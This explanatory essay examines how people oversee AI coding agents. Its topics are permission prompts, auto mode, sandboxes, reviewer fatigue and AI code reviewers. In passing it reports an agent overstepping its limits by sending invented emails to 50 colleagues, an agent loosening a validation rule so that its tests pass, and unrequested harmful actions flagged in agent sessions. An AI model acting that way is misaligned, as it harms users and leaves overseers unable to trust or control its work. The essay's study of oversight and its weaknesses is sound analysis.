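Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company suggests that many users approve by reflex, but the high approval rate does not prove this, because most requests are probably fine.

Suppose two developers each get 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous, and each rejects 30. One rejects all ten dangerous requests and 20 others that she doesn't want. The other rejects 30 at random and catches an average of 0.3 dangerous requests. Both accept 97% of requests.

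Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which shows that they do object to some things. The comparison with commands is suggestive at best, because even an inattentive user may see that a plan doesn't fit her taste or purpose, while most commands to run a test give her nothing to disagree with.

Researchers can get better evidence by planting dangerous commands, as they plant faults in experiments on code review. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

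The decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, failed to understand the command, or cared little about a test environment that contained none of their own code. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. If hasty testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they would account for part of the decline.

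Anthropic used the study to support auto mode, in which an automated check screens actions in place of the user. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. Developers working on their own production systems might do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better before anyone could rely on these prompts as a safeguard.

### From approving steps to interrupting

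*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that experienced Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions increased from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

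That reading is plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of oversight. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users had what they needed or wanted to take over. An agent that runs without approval prompts also gives its user more occasions to interrupt, even if she watches no more closely. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start.

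Even among experienced users, more than nine in ten turns ended without an interruption. The records do not show whether the user watched and found nothing wrong or was not watching at all. Interrupting an agent prevents damage only if the user notices the problem in time, which becomes less likely with each agent added.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals had this problem with patient monitors long before software companies had it with agents. In a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded the monitor alarms in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days. Staff heard 187 alarms per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled irregular heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Nurses who hear so many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, and may miss a real one.

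The same year, Deborah Whalen and colleagues reported on a cardiology ward at Boston Medical Center that had changed its default alarm settings. The ward silenced low-level alarms that reset themselves and required a nurse to respond to every important heart-rate alarm. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, and the team found no harm from missed events. The study compared one ward before and after the change, and serious events are rare enough that a small increase in risk could have gone unnoticed.

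The ward's remedy of adjusting alarm limits partly suits coding agents. A heart monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit, so an engineer can study which limits produce useless alarms and change them. A permission prompt often appears because a command belongs to a broad category, whether or not anything about it looks wrong. The same delete command can clear a temporary folder or destroy the only copy of a customer's data, depending on where it runs. Telling useful prompts from useless ones therefore requires knowledge of the project as well as the command.

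### A survey of mental fatigue from AI

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14% of workers who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. The Boston Consulting Group survey covered 1,488 full-time employees of large US companies (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). According to ITPro, the share reporting this fatigue was 18% in software engineering, 26% in marketing and about 9% among managers and leaders.

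The survey also found that AI work requiring high oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*). Respondents reported that their productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell sharply with four or more. Among those with "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

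These differences are moderate, and all of them come from self-reports collected at one point in time. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), respondents were asked whether they had ever been mentally tired from using or supervising AI tools more than their minds could cope with. Because the question included the cause, respondents had to judge whether AI or something else had made them tired. The word "ever" also means that one bad afternoon counts the same as exhaustion every week. People in demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and feel more tired for other reasons. At most about 208 respondents reported the condition, so comparisons within that group are uncertain.

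The apparent limit of three tools is close to the fan-out of 3.5 in the example, but this is probably a coincidence, because a tool is not an agent and someone who uses four tools may use them hours apart. The survey supports the view that overseeing AI can be tiring, but it does not establish a safe number of agents or test whether fewer prompts would help.

### Batching notices

A tool can hold back messages and deliver them together at set times. When the messages concern the same work, the reviewer only has to regain context once. In the fan-out example, regaining context takes 3 minutes and answering a question takes 5, so three questions from one agent take 24 minutes if answered separately and 18 if answered together.

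Batching works well for notifications that need no response. If a tool delivers blocking requests every half hour, an agent waits 15 minutes on average before anyone sees its question. That delay may be acceptable overnight but unreasonable when a developer could answer in ten seconds. The tool could instead show immediately that a request is waiting and which agent it blocks, and let the developer finish what she is doing before she opens it.

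Rogelberg reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who followed a 200-person technology company for eight months, recommend keeping AI work to a specific block of the day. Boonstra's team introduced quiet hours so that approval requests would not reach people in the evenings and at weekends. Boonstra does not report whether approvals became more careful. When notifications are held and delivered in batches, anything that goes wrong between deliveries stays unseen until the next one, and a long batch can make reviewers rush, which batching was meant to prevent.

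### Ranking them by consequence

A ranked list puts a request to change the production database above one to reformat a file. Few requests may need to be near the top. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents on its public API, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If a developer's requests had the same mix, she would have to review eight in every 1,000 closely. However, Claude classified the actions and could not see everything that customers' systems did with its output.

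Olsen and Goodrich explain how a bad ranking can be worse than none. A security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement will show waving trees throughout a windstorm. Cycling through the cameras would eventually show every door. A ranking of agents' requests could similarly fill the top of the list with routine commands that look alarming, such as deleting temporary files.

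Errors at the bottom of the list do more harm because nobody looks there. A one-line edit that switches off a security check may rank as minor. Small steps can also add up to something that isn't visible in any single request, as when an agent copies customer records into a test file and later uploads the test files. Reading a small random sample of the low-ranked requests would give some idea of how often this happens.

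### Setting limits in advance

A team can also decide beforehand what an agent may do and let it work within those limits without asking. The postcode agent might be free to edit files in the shop's repository and run tests, but have no access to the internet or to customer data. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment, enforces such limits equally well on the first command and the thousandth. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation.

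Boonstra had too few limits in place when she asked an agent in automatic-approval mode to create a button. The agent clicked the new button, connected to an old email agent without safeguards, and sent invented messages to 50 colleagues. She then added a system that checks permissions before any tool runs and removed the old agents.

Auto mode replaces fixed limits with a judgement about each action, and Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes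 to production systems themselves.

Limits on an agent's actions don't reveal bad work done within those limits. The agent that loosened the postcode rule edited a file it was allowed to edit and ran tests it was allowed to run, so no such limit would have stopped it. Without prompts, the developer also sees less of the work as it happens. Suppose that removing prompts lets her agents run unattended for 40 minutes instead of 20, but that she then needs 8 minutes instead of 3 to work out what each has done. If she still takes the usual 5 minutes to respond, her fan-out rises from 3.5 to about 4.1. It would rise to 6 if regaining context still took 3 minutes.

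## The "human reward function problem"

The "human reward function problem" is that automation removes the satisfying part of programming and leaves review and supervision. A developer who supervises several agents finishes more work but solves fewer of the problems herself. The term comes from Pydantic's *The Human-in-the-Loop is Tired*, an essay that Laura Summers (2026) published on 18 February. Summers is a designer and programmer at Pydantic, which makes tools for building and monitoring AI software.

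### From small rewards to supervision

Summers argues that writing code by hand was never easy but gave frequent small rewards, such as solving a problem in one's head, understanding a difficult piece of logic or watching the code compile. A developer who fixed the postcode fault by hand might have had several such moments in an afternoon, as she found the function, saw why it rejected the address and watched a failing test pass. Agents have taken over much of that work. Programmers now do more review and supervision, and have to keep the purpose of a change in mind while a machine produces large amounts of mostly correct code. Summers has spent nearly two full days on a plan for an AI system, only for it to do something like invent components that didn't exist. She concludes that no new rewards have replaced the old ones.

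Her colleague Douwe, who maintains the company's open-source framework for building agents, told her that he woke up every morning to thirty pull requests that other people's AI systems had opened overnight. He had to make a snap judgement on each, because reviewing them all at half an hour apiece would have taken 15 hours. He was tempted to give the reviewing to an AI system too, but wondered what he would then be doing there. He had once enjoyed working with another person on a feature and helping them improve, but now, he said, "there's no person on the other side actually learning anything".

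Summers mostly describes losing the rewards of writing code, whereas Douwe lost a reward that came from reviewing it. Douwe's experience seems to be common. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 322 developers at a large software company compared reviewing now with reviewing before AI-assisted coding. Of these, 62% felt that review was less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half found it less useful for learning new approaches to coding, and 28% disagreed. One engineer told the interviewers that he had become "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

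Summers claims that the work has become less satisfying and more tiring. Surveys and experiments on motivation can test the first claim, and measures of effort and fatigue can test the second. A reader might also infer that dissatisfied reviewers check less well, but only a count of the faults they catch could confirm this. This inference matters most for oversight, because if a reviewer dislikes her work but still finds every fault, her dissatisfaction is a problem for her employer but doesn't make the software less safe for its users.

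### How far the analogy holds

In machine learning, a reward function assigns a number to what an AI system does. Reinforcement learning is a training method that makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. It usually discounts later rewards by multiplying them by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after 30 steps counts for about 0.4 (10 × 0.9³⁰), less than an immediate reward of 1.

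The analogy holds for the timing of rewards. A programmer who runs a test learns within seconds whether her idea worked. A reviewer who approves a sound change sees nothing happen, and if she misses a fault, she may also see nothing for months. Reviewing therefore gives her few rewards and little information to help her improve.

The reward function analogy explains motivation less well. A reward function defines what an AI system is trained to achieve, but a programmer's enjoyment doesn't define good software. She can find it dull to review a change to payment code and still know that the review was the most valuable work she did that day. People also work for pay, out of duty, or because colleagues depend on them.

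Her reward function hasn't necessarily changed, either. She may still enjoy solving puzzles but now have a different set of tasks. This distinction matters in practice because an employer can change the mix of tasks more easily than what people enjoy. Tiredness doesn't fit the analogy, because a low reward makes an action less attractive, while fatigue makes a person less able to perform it. Summers's phrase "dopamine hits" is a figure of speech, since she took no brain measurements.

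### Scoring writing and reviewing

The job characteristics model, which the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham developed in the 1970s, offers a more precise way to compare the two kinds of work. It predicts how motivating a job is from five features, which workers rate from 1 to 7:

motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Variety is the range of skills the job uses. Identity is the extent to which a person completes a whole piece of work, and significance is the work's effect on other people. Autonomy is freedom to decide how to do the work, and feedback is how clearly the work itself shows whether it went well. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

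| Feature | Writing | Reviewing | Possible reason for the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 6 | 4 | Reviewing is mostly reading and judging |
| Identity | 6 | 3 | A reviewer sees one stage of somebody else's work |
| Significance | 5 | 5 | Both affect the same users |
| Autonomy | 6 | 4 | A reviewer can reject a design but did not choose it |
| Feedback | 6 | 2 | Tests answer a writer in seconds, and reviewers may never learn what they missed |
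| Score | 204 | 32 | The maximum is 343 |

Writing scores more than six times as high as reviewing. The drop in feedback from 6 to 2 contributes most to the gap, dividing the score by three. Lower autonomy divides it by 1.5, and the other three features together divide it by about 1.4. Few developers do only one or the other. A job split evenly between writing and reviewing would score about 97 if each rating fell midway between the two columns.

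Later research supports the five features better than the formula. In 1987 Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris reviewed studies of the model and found that adding the ratings predicted outcomes at least as well as multiplying them. When the ratings are added, reviewing still scores lower than writing, but by 38% (18 against 29) instead of 84%. The features were also more closely related to how people felt about their work than to how well they did it, so even a correct score would be a poor guide to how many faults a reviewer finds.

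The formula also leaves out the social features of a job, such as support from colleagues. Stephen Humphrey and colleagues pooled 259 studies in 2007 and found that these features explained a further 17% of the variation in job satisfaction beyond features like those in the model. Douwe no longer has somebody to teach, but because that loss is social, it would hardly affect the score.

Reviewing may also be changing in ways that would raise its ratings. In the *Level Up!* survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. If variety and autonomy each rose to 5 as a result, the score would increase only from 32 to about 43. Raising feedback alone from 2 to 4 would double the score from 32 to 64.

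A Stack Overflow survey fits the model's emphasis on autonomy. Developers named autonomy as their greatest need at work, followed by meaningful problem-solving. Only 25% said they were happy in their current role, but that figure doesn't show whether AI was a factor.

### Enjoyment and satisfaction can diverge

The closest survey evidence on Summers's claim about satisfaction is mixed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited participants through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and discarded 380 other submissions, many of them completed too quickly to be credible.

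Agents made coding more enjoyable for 72% of respondents. Yet 49 of the 198 who answered both questions agreed that agents had made coding more enjoyable and had also reduced their satisfaction with the work. That is roughly a third of everyone who enjoyed coding more. Both answers can be true if a person has fun directing an agent but later feels that she made little of the result herself.

Wu and colleagues also asked how mentally demanding people found ten supervision activities. People who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to agree more strongly that agents had reduced their satisfaction. The correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Demanding supervision and frequent agent errors were much more weakly linked to enjoyment. Asking only whether people enjoy agents would therefore miss much of what Summers describes. However,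 the survey included only current users, which excluded anyone who disliked agents enough to stop using them.

In another study of professional developers, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), nearly half of the participants disagreed that AI made their work more fulfilling. On average, they were neutral about whether it improved their motivation. This is only modest support for Summers, because participants could disagree that AI made their work more fulfilling without thinking it made their work less so. The researchers suggest that the shift towards defining problems and evaluating AI output may make work feel less fulfilling. Participants were most satisfied with AI when it helped with repetitive or structured work such as unit tests and standard code, which was probably never the work they enjoyed most.

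Experiments can separate cause from effect better than these surveys. Fortune (2025) describes four experiments, published in *Scientific Reports*, in which 3,500 participants did everyday work tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for their first task and did a second without it. After working with AI, participants reported 11% less intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task for its own sake, and 20% more boredom.

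The experiments used short writing tasks, and motivation fell when people went back to working alone. This suggests that using an AI system can make unaided work seem duller by comparison, but it doesn't show that supervising one is boring. Summers recommends that programmers allow themselves to write code by hand again, though she finds switching between the two modes "jarring and uncomfortable". If the result applies to programming, coding by hand might at first feel worse than supervising an AI system.

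### Less effort per task, more tasks

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said agents had reduced the mental effort their tasks required. Still, 63% rated at least five of the ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents both reported a lower workload and rated at least five activities that demanding. In the survey for *Level Up!*, 56% said code review drained them more than before AI-assisted coding, and 24% disagreed.

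People may be tired because they take on more tasks. In the online shop example, if agents reduced the effort of each task by 40% and the developer did twice as many, her total effort would rise by 20%, even though she could truthfully report that each task had become easier.

Berkeley researchers Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan saw this pattern at a 200-person technology company. Ye observed people at work, attended their meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews across departments. The study ran from April to December 2025, according to *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026). In an interview with Counts, published by the university, Ye described three ways work intensified. People took on tasks that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, which removed natural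 pauses from the day. They also worked on several things at once, and some ran multiple agents in parallel. They often did these things without being asked.

Employees talked about momentum and new abilities when they described moments of prompting, but when they described their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. A survey might therefore find enthusiasm right after a successful prompt and strain at the end of the month.

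Observing people for months revealed how they came to do more, which a questionnaire would probably have missed. But the study covered only one company, the employees weren't all programmers, and there was no comparison group without AI. Ye warned that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgement and increase errors. This is plausible, but interviews and observation can't show how many errors followed.

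### Do dissatisfied reviewers check less well?

There is almost no direct evidence linking code reviewers' satisfaction to how many faults they catch. No study appears to have measured how satisfied reviewers were and then counted the planted faults they caught. The available evidence concerns tired or busy reviewers, people who write code, or people in other occupations.

The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues. Half of their respondents said they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. This was somewhat more common among people who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work (a correlation of 0.24) or to handle approval requests and interruptions (0.22), though each correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The respondents who approved such code also felt more pressure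 to keep up with others. Dissatisfaction might be another result of demanding supervision and this pressure. The researchers leave open whether demanding supervision leads people to approve code they don't understand or the reverse.

Reviewers surveyed for *Level Up!* reported what we would expect if the claim were true. 53% said they had less patience and focus for review than before AI-assisted coding, while 19% disagreed. About 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. One developer said in an interview that "a switch flipped", after which he no longer had the patience to read line by line. But the survey also found that pressure to review faster had increased, and even a contented reviewer would be less thorough than she wanted if she had too little time.

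Older research asked programmers how their mood affected the code they wrote. In *What happens when software developers are (un)happy* (2017), the consequence of happiness that participants named most often was better code. One recalled improving the interface beyond what was required because the work was exciting. Participants in *Consequences of Unhappiness While Developing Software* (2017) said that unhappiness made their code sloppier and led them to abandon practices that protect quality. These are self-reports, and trouble with the code can also cause the unhappiness. Unhappiness might also affect reviewing differently, since an irritable reviewer could object to more changes and catch more faults.

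*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* links satisfaction and quality in a different occupation. When people had only a passive role in the early stages of a creative task with AI, both their satisfaction and the quality of the work could suffer. Stronger writers may have suffered more when AI took over the creative part. This doesn't show that dissatisfaction lowered the quality, because the passive role could have harmed each separately.

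Job satisfaction and performance are moderately related across occupations. In 2001, Timothy Judge and colleagues combined 312 samples and estimated a correlation of about 0.30, meaning that one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. Doing well can also make people satisfied, so the effect of satisfaction on performance may be even smaller.

*Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) proposes remedies for decision fatigue, the decline in judgement after many decisions. It states as an assumption that affected reviewers tend to procrastinate. Procrastination would lengthen the queue but would not necessarily let more faults through.

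An experiment could settle the question by giving two groups of reviewers the same changes, planted faults and time limit, and varying only what makes the work satisfying. One group might see promptly whether its earlier decisions were right and help a junior colleague who learns from its comments, while the other would send comments to an agent. The second group would have to become less satisfied without becoming more tired. The researchers would also have to keep the feedback from teaching the first group to find the planted faults, for example by planting faults of a different kind from those in the feedback. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of faults caught, each group would need about 290 encounters with a planted fault, or 29 reviewers who each review ten faulty changes.

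Dissatisfaction can also weaken oversight even when reviewers remain careful. A maintainer who no longer enjoys the work may quit, and the project loses all of their review capacity.

### Developers who prefer working with agents

Some experienced programmers greatly enjoy working with agents. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, surveyed 99 developers with an average of nearly 13 years' professional experience. On average, the developers rated their enjoyment of developing software with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6. One said it felt "like rediscovering computers again for the first time". Another, who was on disability, wrote that agents had made it possible to code again.

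The survey covered people the researchers expected to be enthusiastic. They found them through AI-related projects on GitHub, wrote to 4,141 people and received 249 responses, of which they kept 99. They acknowledge that this sample suits their question about feelings less well than some of their other questions. But they also watched 13 other developers at work, whom they recruited mostly through their own networks, and these developers were positive too.

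The enthusiasts still did some of the work themselves. They said they modified the agents' code about half the time, and many made the design decisions. Huang and colleagues conclude that experienced developers enjoy collaborating with agents as long as the developers stay in control. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites similar research in which employees found work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked with AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results. These findings are compatible with Summers's argument, because a developer who shapes a design with an agent keeps much of the problem-solving, while Douwe had to judge thirty finished changes without having helped make them.

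Satisfaction with a tool is weaker evidence against her, because developers can like AI coding tools and still miss writing code by hand. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 71% of participants were satisfied or very satisfied with AI coding tools and 11.3% were dissatisfied.

An average can also hide two groups with opposite experiences. In Lenny's Newsletter's 2026 survey of technology workers, about half felt more capable and confident because of AI, while the others felt less sure of their value. Burnout rose by 11 points in a year. A newsletter's survey is unlikely to represent the whole industry, but this division would explain why Summers's essay and the enthusiasts' accounts can both be accurate.

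### Starting more than anyone can finish

Summers describes prompting as addictive. She compares it to a Skinner box, the cage in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner rewarded animals for pressing a lever, because an agent sometimes returns something brilliant and sometimes garbage. Animals press fast and persistently when the reward comes after an unpredictable number of presses. Summers once stayed up prompting until nearly two in the morning because a plan seemed almost right.

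Her remark complicates her claim that no new rewards have replaced the old ones. A reward that keeps someone at her desk at that hour is evidently strong, whether or not it satisfies her afterwards. But it comes from prompting, and reviewing provides nothing similar. In the job characteristics model, a developer might rate directing agents at 6, 5, 5, 6 and 5 on the five features, for a score of 160, five times the score for reviewing.

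The evidence for compulsion is thin. It consists mainly of personal accounts like Summers's and the Berkeley study's finding that employees sent prompts during their breaks. Neither shows that people kept prompting when they wanted to stop. Someone may work late because a deadline is near or because the task is interesting. The comparison with a Skinner box should also fit less well as agents improve, since a result that is good 95% of the time is fairly predictable.

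A preference for starting new work would worsen the overload even without addiction. Suppose a developer has six hours a day for agent work, and each task takes 10 minutes to start and 30 to review. She can keep up by spending an hour and a half starting tasks and the rest reviewing them.

| Hours spent starting | Tasks started | Changes reviewed | Added to the backlog each day |
|---|---|---|---|
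| 1.5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 12 |

Moving half an hour a day from reviewing changes to starting them creates three more changes and leaves one fewer reviewed. This adds four unreviewed changes to the backlog each day, or 20 in a working week.

Several findings fit such a shift. Summers writes that the number of things a person can start has risen dramatically, while the number she can "thoughtfully finish" has not changed. Willison notes that employees in the Berkeley study revived long-deferred tasks because AI could handle them in the background. Demirer and colleagues measured a gap between lines of code and pull requests, which also fits if the extra lines came from abandoned tasks and not from drafts or padding.

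Other findings suggest that completing work is still rewarding. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 80% used agents to complete tasks faster, which was the most common reason. Huang and colleagues observed a developer who felt good when an agent gave him "something neat and cool" that he could use directly. On GitHub, the share of pull requests involving agents that were merged within two weeks rose during 2026. This makes a large increase in abandoned work unlikely, at least among tasks that reached a pull request. So there is better evidence that checking work has lost its rewards than that completing it has.

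Targets could produce the same behaviour without any change in what people enjoy. The company He and colleagues studied aimed to double merged pull requests per engineer, so developers had a reason to start more work whether or not they enjoyed it. Session logs could help distinguish the two explanations. If developers kept opening new tasks while their own finished changes waited, even where no target rewarded volume, enjoyment of starting work would be the more likely cause.

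The incentive to start work is strongest when somebody else has to check it. If the thirty pull requests Douwe found in the morning came from thirty different people's agents, each person had started only one.

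## Handing review to AI reviewers

Many teams have already handed code review to AI systems, as Douwe at Pydantic was tempted to do. AI reviews are cheap. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports $23.30 in model fees for 270 reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, less than nine cents each. Their value depends on what the AI reviewer finds, what it misses, and how much work its comments create for people.

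### From a changed line to a comment

An AI reviewer usually starts when somebody opens or updates a pull request. The simplest kind gives a language model the changed lines with a little surrounding code and asks for a list of problems. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer OpenAI built into its coding agent Codex. They write that reading only the changed lines is fastest but often misses how a change affects the rest of the code.

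In the postcode example, such a reviewer might detect that the new rule accepts any seven characters. It would miss that the delivery-label program uses the same function, because that program isn't among the changed lines. An AI reviewer with access to the whole repository can search for every use of the function.

An AI reviewer that can also run code can test a possible fault before reporting it. For example, it might write a test that enters seven random characters as a postcode, then run it on the changed code to confirm that the checkout wrongly accepts them. In some systems, the model also rereads its draft comments and revises or drops the weak ones.

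The remaining findings appear as comments beside the relevant lines, and the author can fix the code, reply or ignore them. A team can also let the AI reviewer approve or block the change. A wrong approval is more serious than a wrong comment because it lets a fault into the main code instead of just wasting a few minutes of someone's time.

### Precision and recall

Two quantities describe how well a reviewer finds faults:

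precision = correct comments ÷ all comments

recall = faults found ÷ all faults present

Suppose 100 changes contain 20 faults, each correct comment identifies a different fault, and a developer needs ten minutes to check a comment.

| | Cautious AI reviewer | Sensitive AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 10 | 60 |
| Correct comments | 8 | 12 |
| Precision | 80% | 20% |
| Recall | 40% | 60% |
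| Time spent checking comments | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 hours |
| Time per fault found | 12.5 minutes | 50 minutes |

The sensitive reviewer finds four more faults but takes up more than eight additional hours, about two hours per extra fault. Developers may still miss those faults, because people start to dismiss comments when they find most of them wrong, as hospital staff do with alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues express the choice as a formula for the value of showing a comment:

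value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five through lost concentration, the comment is worth showing only when it is likely enough to be right. For a fault that would waste an hour, the chance has to be at least 23%. For one that would waste ten hours, 2.5% is enough, and for a style problem that would waste 15 minutes, it has to be at least 75%. If the sensitive reviewer makes all the cautious one's comments and 50 others, those 50 are right 8% of the time. At that rate, they are worth reading only if a typical fault would waste more than about three hours.

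Checking an AI reviewer's comment can take a long time. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled a comment that she thought was wrong until an hour's work showed her it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments also found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

An AI reviewer can raise its recall by reporting less certain findings, but this lowers its precision. A better reviewer can improve both. *CR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, found that self-criticism raised recall but produced more noise. In its successor, *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that self-criticism increased both the share of faults found and the share of useful comments for all four models they tested.

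### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

According to Trębacz, by November 2025 OpenAI's AI reviewer was checking every pull request in the company's internal repositories and more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. OpenAI chose precision over recall because it expected developers to bypass a noisy tool, but projects could adjust the balance through written instructions.

The general-purpose model GPT-5 made many valuable comments when it worked only from the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. When OpenAI let it read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

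More than 80% of developers' reactions to the comments were positive, and authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments. Both figures are evidence of precision, because they cover only the comments the AI reviewer made. A missed fault produces no comment to react to. The cautious reviewer in the example could get a thumbs-up for eight of its ten comments while 12 of the 20 faults went into the main code.

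Pereira and colleagues tested nine AI review systems on 174 known faults in 11 open-source Python projects. AI graders judged 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it found only 8.1% of the faults. The best of the other eight systems found about a third. All nine systems are older than the newest models.

A recall of one third is more encouraging than it looks, because the test included only faults that earlier reviewers had missed. Pereira and colleagues started with faults that users had reported, traced each to the merged pull request that introduced it, and had the AI systems review that pull request. An AI reviewer that finds a third of these faults would be a useful addition to human review. The test cannot show whether it could replace human review, because it contains no faults that people caught.

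OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but it gives no figures or comparison group. Such data would be better evidence about missed faults than developers' reactions. Trębacz said people were starting to rely on the AI reviewer as proof that code was safe, a case of automation bias.

### Could an AI reviewer approve changes alone?

Shen and colleagues tested three newer models, all Claude 5.5, as gatekeepers for 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stronger tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the repository and run their own tests. Each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does.

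| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviews rejected 41% of wrong patches and 9% of correct ones. More than half of the patches in the sample were wrong, which is a higher share than usual. The researchers found that stronger tests reject about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. At that rate, 167 of 1,000 such patches would be wrong. An AI reviewer with the average rejection rates above would reject about 69 of them along with 71 correct ones, so about half of its rejections would be mistaken. About 11% of the patches it accepted would still be wrong, compared with 17% without any review.

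So the AI gate would remove some bad changes but leave most. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of gate, so they had no obvious reason to want an unfavourable result.

### Faster decisions in a million pull requests

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied AI reviewers in everyday use by analysing 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They divided each project's history into a period before generative AI reviewers, one with language models that only commented, and one with agents that could look up project context and run tools.

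The researchers recorded who commented on each pull request and in what order, for example "human, agent, human, accepted". A statistical model then grouped sequences in which the types of reviewer tended to follow one another in similar ways. This produced ten patterns of collaboration, including reviews that an agent started and reviews by several agents.

They measured speed as the number of days from opening to decision per thousand changed lines. For quality, they counted six "review smells", which are warning signs in the review process:

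| Smell | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sleeping review | The decision takes more than two days |
| Review buddies | One reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests |
| Large changeset | More than 500 lines change |
| Ping-pong | Reviewers request changes more than three times |
| Missing context | The description is empty or lacks background |
| Lack of review | Nobody except the author takes part |

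Projects that had gradually adopted AI reviewers took 6.0 days per thousand lines to decide on a change once agents were reviewing, down from 8.5 before AI. Projects that had moved quickly to agents went from 10.4 days to 5.9. The remaining 22% of projects, which had used the earlier language models on nearly every change, did not get significantly faster.

Decisions probably came faster because people did less of the inspection. In 75% to 95% of the reviews that an agent started or several agents shared, an agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote that they could not reproduce the bug but that the change looked "very reasonable", and the project merged it.

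Review quality did not improve by the researchers' measure. Between 78% and 94% of reviews involving AI had at least one smell, compared with 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone. Most of the difference came from review buddies, which affected 53% of reviews with agents and 16% of those without AI. An AI reviewer that reads every change will almost always count as a review buddy, whether or not it reviews well. The smells also don't measure how many faults reviewers miss, so the study cannot show whether more faults got through.

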